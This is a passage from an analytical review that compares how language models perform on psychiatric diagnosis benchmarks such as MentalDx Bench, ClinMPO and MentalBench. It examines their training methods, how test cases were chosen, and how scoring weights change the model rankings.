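| ClinicalGPT-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | −11.4 points | −4.2 points | −30 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | −4.2 points | −3.5 points | −25 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | +3.5 points | +6.2 points | +44 |

Assuming independent samples, the three differences in disorder accuracy are each between 2 and 2.4 standard errors, so they are probably real, though each could be partly luck. ClinicalGPT-R1's loss in category accuracy is more than four standard errors, so further training almost certainly made the model worse at this task.

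In these pairs, medical training was associated with a loss at 7B and a gain at 72B, and averaging the medical models together hides both. The models involved in the two losses chose disorders within a category about as well as random guessing would, so a difference of 25 or 30 patients is weak evidence of what they know about psychiatry.

ClinicalGPT-R1 came last on MentalDx Bench, but its training did improve its diagnoses in other specialties. Lan and colleagues tested it on 3,500 cases from seven hospital departments: respiratory medicine, gastroenterology, urology, cardiology, immunology, neurology and endocrinology. It clearly beat its base model in both Chinese and English. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, reports that ClinicalGPT-R1 also had the top score on the survey's diagnostic reasoning test, in a comparison that included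 much larger general-purpose models.

The contrast has at least two possible explanations. None of the seven departments is psychiatry, so training may have improved ClinicalGPT-R1's handling of heart and lung disease without helping it with mental disorders, or may have pushed it towards physical explanations. Sun and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, citing gaps in what the medical training covers. Alternatively, training on long written answers may have made the model worse at filling in a strict form. The contradictory answers give this some support, since ClinicalGPT-R1 put 39% of the disorders it identified correctly in the wrong category, compared with 26% for its base model. The difference matters in practice because a hospital can work around a formatting problem much more easily than a lack of psychiatric knowledge.

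HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained on medical exam questions instead. Chen and colleagues collected 192,000 multiple-choice questions, removed the easy and ambiguous ones, and rewrote the remaining 40,000 as open questions. On the medical benchmarks in their paper, the 8B version gained 8.5 points over its Llama base. Exam questions resemble those benchmarks much more than they resemble a psychiatric admission record, which may explain why the gain didn't carry over to the 7B version here. The 72B version did gain, perhaps because a larger model can better apply what it learns from exams to a different kind of text, but this is a guess based on one pair of models at one size.

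Even the gain at 72B can't be credited to medical knowledge alone. Chen and colleagues trained their models to reason, as did Lan and colleagues. During reinforcement learning, both teams gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and nothing for an answer without reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B was therefore trained both to reason before answering and to solve medical problems, while Qwen2.5-72B had neither kind of extra training. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third model, trained from Qwen2.5-72B to reason about non-medical problems only.

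## What medical training adds when the starting model is the same

Of the three medical models compared with their own base models on MentalDx Bench, two were less accurate than the base and one was more accurate. Their developers had trained them on general medicine, whereas Sun and colleagues trained MentalSeek-Dx on the benchmark's task. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, the base model that did worse after other teams' medical training, and raised its disorder accuracy from 14.8% to 67.6%, eight points above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

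The label "medical model" covers both models trained broadly on medical text and questions and models trained on the target task itself. Training on the target task produces much larger gains, but it is harder to know how far those gains extend beyond the test.

### How MentalSeek-Dx learned the task

Sun and colleagues first worked with psychiatrists to build a knowledge base. It defines each of the 16 categories and gives the typical symptoms, required criteria and similar conditions for each disorder. The entry for binge eating disorder, for example, requires binges at least once a week for three months, distress afterwards and no regular purging or other compensatory behavior.

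DeepSeek-R1 used these entries to label and rewrite the 15,000 training cases. For the worked reasoning, the team prompted a language model to write as a doctor thinking aloud. The prompt for the first step already contained the correct category, and the prompt for the last step contained the code the reasoning had to reach. The examples therefore contain neat reasoning written to reach a known answer, rather than a record of how any psychiatrist arrived at a diagnosis.

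Reinforcement learning then focused on cases the fine-tuned model had got wrong. The reward has the three parts described earlier (category, candidate list and final diagnosis), and their weights change in three steps, from 2:1:1 to 1:2:1 to 1:1:2. Near misses therefore score lower as training goes on. For example, an answer that has the right category and lists the right disorder second, but picks the wrong one as the final diagnosis, scores 2.75 out of 4 in the first step, 2.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third.

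Sun and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Version | 7B category accuracy (%) | 7B disorder accuracy (%) | 7B patients with the right disorder | 14B disorder accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.5 | 14.8 | 105 | 29.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.1 | 42.6 | 303 | 47.4 |
| Fine-tuning with staged reasoning | 82.0 | 62.8 | 447 | 64.5 |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 66.0 | 470 | 67.3 |
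| Adding the changing weights | 82.6 | 67.6 | 481 | 70.1 |

At 7B, the model diagnosed 198 more patients correctly after plain fine-tuning and another 144 with staged reasoning. Both gains are far too large to be luck. Adding the changing weights gained 11 more patients, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

Sun and colleagues attribute the second gain to the clinical order of the steps. But the staged version also generates much more text before answering, and Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model. Some of the 144-patient gain may come from reasoning at length, whatever the order. Training another version on the same cases with unstructured reasoning would separate the effect of order from the effect of length.

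Part of the total gain comes from filling in the answer form more accurately. The base model named the correct disorder in 105 cases but put it in the wrong category in 27 of them, while the final model did this in 3 of 481. Most of the gain must come from something else, because when the final model chose the right category, it also chose the right disorder 81% of the time, compared with 23% for the base model and 72% for Claude.

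The 7B model's category accuracy is no better than that of the best general-purpose models (Qwen3-Max scored 83.1%), so its whole advantage lies in telling apart disorders within the same category. It correctly diagnosed 56 more patients than Claude, and the mood, neurocognitive and psychotic categories account for 43 of that difference. Among the 161 patients with mood or psychotic disorders, it was right about 89 and Claude about 61. This result is important because these are the patients an ordinary ward sees most.

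### What the 53-point gain measures

MentalSeek-Dx had several advantages over the models it was compared with. It was trained on 14,093 cases using the benchmark's own list of diagnoses, an average of about 185 cases per disorder. The general-purpose models received that list only in the prompt.

MentalSeek-Dx may also have been trained on records that resemble the test records. Sun and colleagues state that no training case appears in the benchmark, but they don't name the hospital that supplied the training cases or the hospitals that supplied the test cases. The two benchmark records they print belong to different women with different illnesses, yet both give a temperature of 36.3°C, a pulse of 86, a breathing rate of 20 and a blood pressure of 127/78. Much of the surrounding examination text is also the same, which looks like the result of a hospital template. If the training cases came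 from the same hospital, or one that writes records in a similar way, MentalSeek-Dx learned that style of record as well as psychiatry. The team tested it only on MentalDx Bench, so we don't know how much accuracy it would lose on records from other sources.

The largest uncertainty is whether the other models were given the diagnostic criteria. The main text mentions only a list of categories and disorders. The appendix prints one prompt with the category definitions and another with the full criteria for a disorder, followed by a yes-or-no question. If the other models were given those prompts, they had much of the same information as MentalSeek-Dx. But their printed answers are in formats that no prompt in the appendix asks for. The answers from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B and gpt-oss-120b each contain a category, a list of candidate disorders and a final code, which are the three steps that MentalSeek-Dx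 was trained to produce. Claude's answer is a free-form discussion that ends with a named disorder and its category, without a code.

A simple experiment would be to give DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-7B without the medical training, the relevant knowledge base entries at test time. If either came close to 67.6%, a hospital could get most of the benefit by writing a better prompt. In the simulated-patient study by Mohammadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher with added tools and instructions, which suggests this might help, but the difference could be due to chance.

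DeepSeek-R1 labelled all of MentalSeek-Dx's training cases, but on the benchmark, where psychiatrists supplied the labels, it scored 55.2% and MentalSeek-Dx scored 12 points higher. This is evidence against the idea that MentalSeek-Dx merely copied DeepSeek-R1. The way DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the training records may explain the gain. If it mislabelled a patient and then rewrote the record until it met the criteria for the wrong label, the label became correct for the rewritten record, though the record no longer described the patient. MentalSeek-Dx could then learn what each disorder looks like even though DeepSeek-R1 often misjudged real cases.

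The same step also narrows the training data, because every rewritten record contains the core criteria for exactly one disorder. A model trained only on such records has no examples of patients with two disorders, or of notes with too little information to support a diagnosis.

I think the gain is strong evidence that a small model can learn to sort records like these into these 76 codes, but much weaker evidence of general psychiatric skill.

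### A narrower task with the same base model

Sha, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MDD-Thinker*, also started from Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it only to judge whether a person has major depression. Their data came from UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 British adults. They turned 22 facts about each participant, such as sleep, income, cholesterol and happiness, into a short paragraph. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 82.7%. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, which alone raised accuracy to about 78%.

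This is another large gain from training on the target task, and the trained model also beat conventional machine-learning methods trained on the same data, the best of which reached 71.2%. But the base model's figures exactly match those for direct answers in a separate test of answer styles. Those answers averaged 36 tokens (word fragments), while the trained model's averaged 358, so the 18.6-point gain combines medical training with a change from answering at once to reasoning first.

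The choice of cases also makes the accuracy hard to interpret. Sha and colleagues kept only cases that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 all classified correctly, but do not make clear whether they also filtered the test cases this way. The published error rates imply that about 44% of the test cases had depression, compared with 4.7% of the study's participants. If a model with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate were used on a group in which 4.7% had depression, fewer than one in five of the people it called depressed would have the condition.

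### ClinMPO: four sizes and three kinds of training

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained three versions of each of four sizes of Qwen3 on the same 7,112 multiple-choice questions. The first version had fine-tuning only. The second added standard reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for choosing the right option. The third used their own method, ClinMPO, which replaces that reward with a graded one.

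The grades come from another language model, ClinRM. The team trained it on 18,569 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-5 had generated from 4,474 psychiatry articles. ClinRM gives each answer 0 or 2 points on five clinical matters: the cause of the illness, the symptoms, the examination findings, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment. It then gives −1 or 1 for clarity and −1 or 1 for organisation:

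$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j + s_{\text{clarity}} + s_{\text{organisation}}$$

The total runs from −2 to 12. Five psychiatry experts wrote the scoring rules once, and nobody had to grade the thousands of answers produced during training.

All versions then answered the same 1,737 test questions:

| Qwen3 size | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Standard reinforcement learning (%) | ClinMPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
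| 0.6B | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| 1.7B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| 4B | 24.8 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 8B | 28.3 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 32.4 |

Lin and colleagues checked two of these gains with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that exactly one of two versions answered correctly. If $b$ is the number that only the trained model got right and $c$ the number that only the base model got right, the test statistic is roughly

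$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Two equally good versions should split these questions about evenly. At 4B parameters, ClinMPO was 98 questions ahead of the base model, a lead that chance would produce about twice in 10,000 tries (P = 0.0002). At 8B it was 71 ahead (P = 0.01). Both gains are probably real. At 0.6B the gain was four questions.

The evidence for the graded reward is weaker. ClinMPO beat standard reinforcement learning by 31 questions with the 4B model and 23 with the 8B model. Each difference is about one standard error if the samples are treated as independent. Lin and colleagues report no paired test for this comparison. ClinMPO did come first at all four model sizes, which is mildly encouraging.

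The choice of training questions may also have held back the standard method. Judging by the published counts, Qwen3-8B could already answer about nine in ten of them. When all of a model's answers to a question are correct, they earn the same simple reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. ClinRM can still score one correct answer above another, so ClinMPO's edge might shrink if both methods trained on harder questions.

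ClinRM also judged clarity more reliably than clinical accuracy. Three clinicians compared answers to 521 questions without knowing which model wrote them. When neither the clinicians nor ClinRM rated the answers as tied, they agreed every time on clarity but only 72% of the time on clinical accuracy. Even so, the clinicians found fewer clinical errors in ClinMPO's answer for 49% of the questions, and more for 22%.

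### How a panel of 13 models shaped the test

Qwen3-8B scored only 28.3% on the multiple-choice test because of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They collected 8,849 psychiatry questions from six public sets and gave them to 13 language models. They put the questions that at least nine models answered correctly into the training set and used the other 1,737 as the test. Before this split, Qwen3-8B had been right on 81.9% of the questions it answered.

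This selection makes the test hard, but most models may also miss a question because its official answer is wrong or ambiguous. Such answers will therefore be more common in the test set than in the original collection. Qwen3-8B was also on the panel, so its own mistakes helped select the questions on which Lin and colleagues compared it with its trained version. Some of the 8B gain could be regression to the mean. The 4B model was not on the panel, so its 5.6-point gain is better evidence of what the training adds.

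Many answers on this test may be close to guesses. The printed questions have between four and ten options, so guessing would score somewhere from 10% to 25%, and the 4B base model did no better than one a seventh of its size. The questions that a ClinMPO model got right also overlapped with those its base model got right no more than chance would predict (the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.03). At 4B, the trained model missed roughly 300 of the 430 questions its base model had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 400 that the base model had missed. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that ClinMPO reorganised the model's answers, but near-guessing or a mistake in matching the two sets of answers would produce much the same pattern. I'd want to see the individual answers before drawing any conclusion about reasoning.

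Lin and colleagues also had 300 senior medical students from one university in Shandong, China, answer the questions, collecting six answers to each. The students averaged 30.9% and the 8B model scored 32.4%. The difference is 26 questions, or about 1.3 standard errors of the model's score, so the model is best described as roughly level with the students. The students had studied psychiatry but were not psychiatrists, and some of the questions were in English. The panel had also picked questions for being hard for language models, which is little indication of how hard they are for people.

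ClinMPO's 8B model ranked first among 31 open-source entries, but the ranking left out stronger models from the panel that had answered the original question set. DeepSeek-R1 answered 7,834 of the original 8,849 questions correctly. Even if it got all 7,112 training questions right, its other 722 correct answers were on test questions, so it scored at least 41.6% on the test set. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 scored at least 46.5%. The panel may have used somewhat different prompts, but these minimum scores are nine and 14 points above that of ClinMPO's model, which are large gaps. Small models improved after training on psychiatry questions but remained well behind large general-purpose ones.

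Nor is this strictly a diagnosis test. The questions also cover treatment, law and ethics. One asks what a therapist should do on noticing hostility towards a client who reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. (The reference answer is to consult a colleague.)

### Broad medical training in general medicine

MentalSeek-Dx and ClinMPO were both trained on the kind of question they were later tested on. The largest comparison of models with and without broad medical training comes from outside psychiatry and is now two years old. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) tested ten medical language models against their own base models in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. Developers had made most of the medical models by training the base models further on medical articles, guidelines or exam questions.

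Earlier claims for these models often had weak support. The ten models belong to seven families, and the developers of three had not compared their models with the base at all. None of the developers had tested whether the differences could be due to chance. The comparisons could also mislead because a prompt that suits the medical model may not suit its base.

Jeong and colleagues therefore chose a prompt for each model separately. When a prompt included three worked examples, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 layouts and ten sets of examples, and kept whichever did best on a set of practice questions. To measure uncertainty, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the gap between the models' scores each time. They counted a gap as a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps excluded zero.

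| Type of question | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better (%) | Tie (%) | Base model better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

Each percentage is a share of all combinations of a model pair and a test. The first version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024), covered seven medical language models and found almost the same pattern, with the medical model better in 12.1% of cases and worse in 38.2%.

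Medical training seems to have damaged some models' ability to give a usable answer more than it damaged their knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to choose an option letter, the share of knowledge-question comparisons that the medical models lost fell from over a third to 14.6%, and most comparisons became ties. This supports the suspicion that ClinicalGPT-R1's poor result on MentalDx Bench was partly a formatting problem.

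Differences in answer formatting can also make a medical model look better than it is. Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base, Llama 2 70B, on seven of eight clinical-note tests when the prompt had no examples. Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have failed to reply in the expected format. With three examples in the prompt, only three of the tests remained, and Clinical-Camel lost two and won none. Med42-v1-70B, which has the same base, still beat Llama 2 70B on two of those three, so formatting can't account for every gain.

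Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both members of each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models now had a small average lead of 1.6 points on knowledge questions and no significant lead on clinical notes. One likely reason the earlier medical training added little is that the base models had already been trained on a good deal of medical text.

These results don't settle whether medical training helps current models. All ten medical models came from 2023 or 2024, and most learned by predicting or imitating text. Newer ones such as Baichuan-M2 and HuatuoGPT-o1 are also trained with reinforcement learning and reason before answering. None of the study's tests was specifically about psychiatry. Safe-Psych, a benchmark discussed below, does compare Google's newer MedGemma with its base model on psychiatric cases. The study's methods are still more useful than its results,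 because it tuned the prompt for each model. Few of the psychiatric comparisons do this, and a single fixed prompt can easily favour one side.

Practice on similar questions explains some, but apparently not all, of the gain from target-task training. In *M-QALM* (2024), a study of medical question answering, fine-tuned models improved on test sets they had not trained on. A manual check traced about 60% of the improvement to similar questions in the training data. The rest looks more like learning that carries over to new questions. Neither MentalSeek-Dx nor ClinMPO has had a comparable check. Lin and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions, but this can miss questions that test the same fact in different words.

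### The argument for a small local specialist

A hospital may have good reasons, including privacy, to prefer a 7B or 8B model even if a frontier model scores higher. If the law or the hospital's own rules forbid sending psychiatric records to an outside company, Claude's accuracy is irrelevant. Sun and colleagues did all their labelling and rewriting on computers inside the medical centre.

A small model is also cheaper to run. At two bytes per parameter, a 7B model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one graphics card, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs nearly a hundred times as much. A large institution can also afford to train a small model. Lin and colleagues used a single server with eight graphics processors. They point to Shandong, where nearly 440,000 people were registered with severe mental disorders at the end of 2019. About 81% lived in rural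 areas, and community health centres handled their regular follow-up. A model that runs without an expensive server or a cloud service could be used in such places, though Lin and colleagues haven't yet tested theirs in practice.

A hospital also has more control over a model stored on its own machines, because the model stays the same until the hospital replaces it. A company can change or withdraw the model behind its service, and a hospital that has carefully tested the old version must then repeat its testing.

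All of this favours small open-weight models, but not necessarily medical ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is general-purpose and can also run locally. The MentalSeek-Dx team ran the full DeepSeek-R1 on site to prepare its training data, so for that hospital privacy alone didn't require a small model. A medical model therefore has to be more accurate to be worth choosing. On MentalDx Bench, MentalSeek-Dx-7B beat gpt-oss-20b by 22 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 12. This result is the best argument for local specialists in this literature, but it depends on one benchmark built by the specialist's own developers.

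The advantage may also shrink as base models improve. The same training added 53 points to Qwen2.5-7B but 40 to the stronger 14B version, and ClinMPO added 5.6 points to a 4B model but 4.1 to an 8B model. Both times the larger model still scored higher after training, so a hospital would want to repeat the training on a newer base model every year or two. It would also need to retrain if its list of diagnoses changed.

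A hospital considering a medical model could test it on a few hundred recent records whose diagnoses the hospital's own psychiatrists have confirmed. It should compare the medical model with its base model, given the diagnostic criteria in the prompt, and with the best general-purpose model the hospital can run. If the medical model doesn't outperform both, the hospital has little reason to take on the work of maintaining it.

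## MentalBench: how answer format and weighting change the ranking

Every patient in MentalDx Bench has exactly one diagnosis, and the prompt asks for one. In most *MentalBench* cases, a model must also work out how many diagnoses to give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall among the 22 models tested, at 62.7%, and closed models took the first seven places. But much of their lead over the open-weight models comes from how many disorders each model tends to name and how many cases of each type the benchmark contains.

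### From a graph of rules to 24,750 cases

The synthetic cases come from a knowledge graph that links each of the 23 disorders to its symptoms and to the DSM-5 criteria for diagnosing it. The developers built the graph with psychiatrists. In the graph, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five symptoms, including a core symptom, over at least two weeks.

The graph also has 87 entries for pairs of disorders that clinicians can confuse. Each entry lists what triggers the doubt and the rules for resolving it. For example, a depressed patient with some hypomanic symptoms might have bipolar II disorder. The diagnosis remains major depression if the symptoms fall short of a hypomanic episode and the patient has never had one, but a past episode makes it bipolar II.

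To make a case, a program draws a set of symptoms from the graph, gives the patient an age, sex, job and marital status, and picks a concrete form for each symptom. Loss of interest, for instance, may appear as giving up hobbies or avoiding friends. The program creates five patients from each set of symptoms, and three language models each write up every patient in 150 to 200 words.

The cases come in four types:

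| Type | What the text contains | Correct answer | Cases | Share of all cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complete chart in clinical language | One disorder | 1,725 | 7.0 |
| 2 | A patient's own account, with too few symptoms for the full criteria | One disorder | 3,450 | 13.9 |
| 3 | A patient's own account that leaves two disorders possible | Both disorders | 6,525 | 26.4 |
| 4 | A similar account with a detail that excludes one of the two | One disorder | 13,050 | 52.7 |

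The printed schizophrenia examples show the differences. In the Type 1 case, a 29-year-old sound engineer has declined over 14 months and has had delusions and heard voices for the past four months. The Type 2 patient describes two rough months of seeing his old firm's cars everywhere, hearing whispers and having a metallic taste in his mouth.

The Type 3 patient is a nurse who smells something rotting and believes she has a special power to heal. She is also exhausted, hopeless and losing weight. A model must name both correct diagnoses, schizophrenia and major depression with psychotic features.

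Type 4 adds the deciding detail. In one version, the nurse's sense of a calling and the smell are there every day, whatever her mood, and the answer is schizophrenia. In the other, the strange experiences disappear on her rare good days, and the answer is psychotic depression.

### One point for the exact set

For Types 1 and 2, the prompt asks for the single best of the four options. For Types 3 and 4, it asks for "one or more" and tells the model to decide whether one diagnosis or several are correct. If $Y$ is the set of correct disorders and $\hat{Y}$ the set the model names, then

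$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{Y} = Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model that names both schizophrenia and psychotic depression for the nurse scores 1 on the Type 3 case and 0 on both Type 4 versions. A model that always names only the more likely of the two can score on Type 4 but never on Type 3. The overall score is the share of all 24,750 cases with an exact match. The last column below gives the unweighted average of the four types.

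| Model | Type 1 (%) | Type 2 (%) | Type 3 (%) | Type 4 (%) | Overall, as published (%) | Types weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 | 62.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 | 62.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2 | 87.4 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.0 | 88.5 | 9.0 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 69.3 |
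| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.4 | 85.3 | 27.9 | 61.0 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 80.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 52.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9 | 80.8 | 39.8 | 35.0 | 47.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 | 83.0 | 49.2 | 30.9 | 47.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.3 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 28.6 | 47.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.2 | 82.3 | 44.8 | 31.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2 | 83.1 | 48.0 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
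| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.9 | 83.1 | 52.8 | 18.3 | 41.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.8 | 78.3 | 48.3 | 15.8 | 38.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.8 | 75.5 | 52.3 | 14.1 | 38.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.9 | 84.1 | 52.5 | 9.2 | 36.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9 | 76.9 | 50.7 | 11.6 | 36.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 71.0 | 40.1 | 14.2 | 33.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.7 | 64.9 | 34.0 | 18.4 | 33.3 | 49.3 |
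| Qwen3-8B | 89.7 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 2.5 | 33.1 | 56.4 |
| MentaLLaMA-13B | 52.2 | 46.8 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| MentaLLaMA-7B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 2.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 22.4 |

On the complete charts, the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models did worse on the fragmentary accounts than on the charts. The paper calls this drop universal, but GPT-5-mini scored 17 points higher on the fragments and GPT-4o five points higher. Both types of question require a single-letter answer, so the odd results are these two models' low chart scores, which the paper doesn't explain.

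Claude's half-point lead over GPT-5.1 amounts to about 129 of the 24,750 cases. These cases come from only 1,650 combinations of symptoms and rules, each written up 15 times, so they may not be independent. If they were, each score would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. If a model tends to get all 15 versions right or all 15 wrong, the standard error could be as high as 1.2 points, and the order of the top five models would be uncertain.

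### Too many diagnoses or too few

Open-weight and closed models differ most on Types 3 and 4, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-72B beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 38 points on the ambiguous cases and lost by 57 on the clear ones.

On the clear cases, Qwen2.5-72B included the correct diagnosis in 96.1% of its answers, compared with 92.6% for Claude. But it usually added another disorder. Naming more disorders makes including the correct one more likely, but exact matching gives no credit for answers with extra diagnoses. On Type 4, nine of the 22 models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

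*MentalBench* reports sensitivity on Type 4 for six models. Each of these cases has one correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of cases in which the model names the right disorder, alone or with others. Subtracting the exact-match score gives the share in which it names the right disorder and at least one other. The table compares that share with how often the same model names exactly the two correct disorders in an ambiguous case.

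| Model | Clear cases: right disorder plus another (%) | Ambiguous cases: exactly the two right disorders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.8 | 52.5 |

A model that could tell the two kinds of case apart would have a low number in the first column and a high one in the second, but none of the six does. The second column leaves out answers that pair a right disorder with a wrong one, so it somewhat understates how often the models gave several diagnoses. Even so, each model seems to favor naming either one disorder or several, whether or not the text settles the diagnosis.

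Exact matching makes these habits look like large differences in ability. A gentler measure is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity $S$ and positive predictive value $P$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P + S}$$

On the 19,575 cases of Types 3 and 4 combined, Claude leads Qwen2.5-72B by 25 points on exact match and by about eight on F1. Research outside psychiatry also suggests that wrong answers carry information. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. They found that recording which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled the statistical information each question gave about the model's ability.

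#### Two diagnoses or two possibilities

Wording partly explains the closed models' low Type 3 scores. According to the paper, a model that names only one of the two disorders misses "valid comorbidities", meaning disorders that the patient has at the same time. But the instructions for writing these cases were to describe a patient whose diagnosis cannot be determined from the text. The nurse's psychotic symptoms may come from schizophrenia or from psychotic depression, which are competing explanations rather than comorbidities.

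The prompt asks which diagnoses are correct. This can be read as "which disorders does the patient have?", so a model can reasonably give only the more likely one. MentalBench also includes a prompt that asks which diagnoses are *consistent* with the account. That wording fits Type 3 much better, but MentalBench compares the prompts only on Type 4.

### What happens when the prompt gives the number

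In that comparison, the researchers gave models the Type 4 cases with three instructions: choose every diagnosis that applies, choose one or more, or choose only one. All of these models did well when told to choose only one, and much worse under the other two instructions. The single-answer prompt still makes a model choose between the two similar disorders, so the models must be able to apply many of the rules that separate them, but they have trouble deciding when a rule has excluded a diagnosis.

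In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on 1,604 questions from fields such as law, news and biomedicine. Every question had at least two correct options, and the best of 27 models chose exactly the right set on 41.8% of questions. In another test, three models averaged 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 54.0% when the prompt gave the number of correct options for each question. When the prompt gave only the average number across all questions, they scored 27.3%, lower than with the ordinary prompt.

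On SATA-BENCH, nearly all the models chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B chose about one too few per question, whereas open-weight models tend to name too many disorders on the clear cases of *MentalBench*. The number of correct options may explain the difference. SATA-BENCH questions have between three and four correct options on average, while a Type 4 case has one. A model that tends to choose about two options, whatever the question, would choose too few on SATA-BENCH and too many on Type 4 cases.

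A side experiment also suggests how easily the ranking can change. It tested whether models do better on cases written by their own family and found no sign that they do. GPT-5.1 scored between 35% and 37% whichever model had written the cases, and Qwen3-235B scored between 58% and 60%. Qwen3-235B therefore led by more than 20 points, whereas GPT-5.1 led by 15 points in the main ranking. The paper doesn't specify which case types or prompt the experiment used.

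### How the weighting moves GPT-5-mini from fourth to twelfth

Type 4 makes up 53% of the benchmark because each of the 87 pairs of similar disorders yields one kind of ambiguous case and two kinds of clear case, one for each disorder. The researchers did not choose the proportions to match how often psychiatrists meet each situation.

The overall score weights each type by its share of the cases. For GPT-5-mini, the sum is

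$$0.070 \times 71.0 + 0.139 \times 88.5 + 0.264 \times 9.0 + 0.527 \times 77.7 = 60.6$$

and for Qwen2.5-72B it is

$$0.070 \times 93.9 + 0.139 \times 83.1 + 0.264 \times 52.8 + 0.527 \times 18.3 = 41.7$$

GPT-5-mini leads Qwen2.5-72B by 19 points, but 41 of its 60.6 points come from Type 4, where its tendency to name one disorder produces the right answer. If the four types count equally, GPT-5-mini scores 61.6% and Qwen2.5-72B 62.0%. With this weighting, GPT-5-mini drops from fourth place to twelfth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from first to fourth.

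Equal weights are no more correct than the published ones, because they give 1,725 charts as much influence as 13,050 clear self-reports. A hospital that wants a model to suggest possibilities for a psychiatrist to investigate would care about Type 3, while one that wants a single code for a finished chart would care about Type 1.

Five closed models (GPT-5.1, the two Claude models and the two Gemini models) beat every open-weight model under both weightings. But the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model shrinks from 15.6 points to 5.4 when the weighting changes.

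### Size within a family

According to *MentalBench*, performance "generally improves with model scale". In the published ranking, this holds for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, where every larger model beat the smaller ones. It doesn't hold for the other two general-purpose open-weight families, where Qwen2.5-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B by 5.4 points and Gemma 3 12B beat Gemma 3 27B by 1.7. Comparing closed with open-weight models provides little evidence about scale, because the two groups differ in more than size, as they do on MentalDx Bench.

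The claim fits the Type 2 cases best. On these, accuracy rises with model size throughout the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, though the gain from Qwen2.5-32B to 72B is negligible. On Type 4, the accuracy of the Gemma 3 models fell with size, from 18.4% at 4B to 15.8% at 12B and 9.2% at 27B, while on Type 3 it rose from 34.0% to 48.3% to 52.5%. The larger Gemma models seem to have named both disorders more often, which helped them on Type 3 and hurt them on Type 4.

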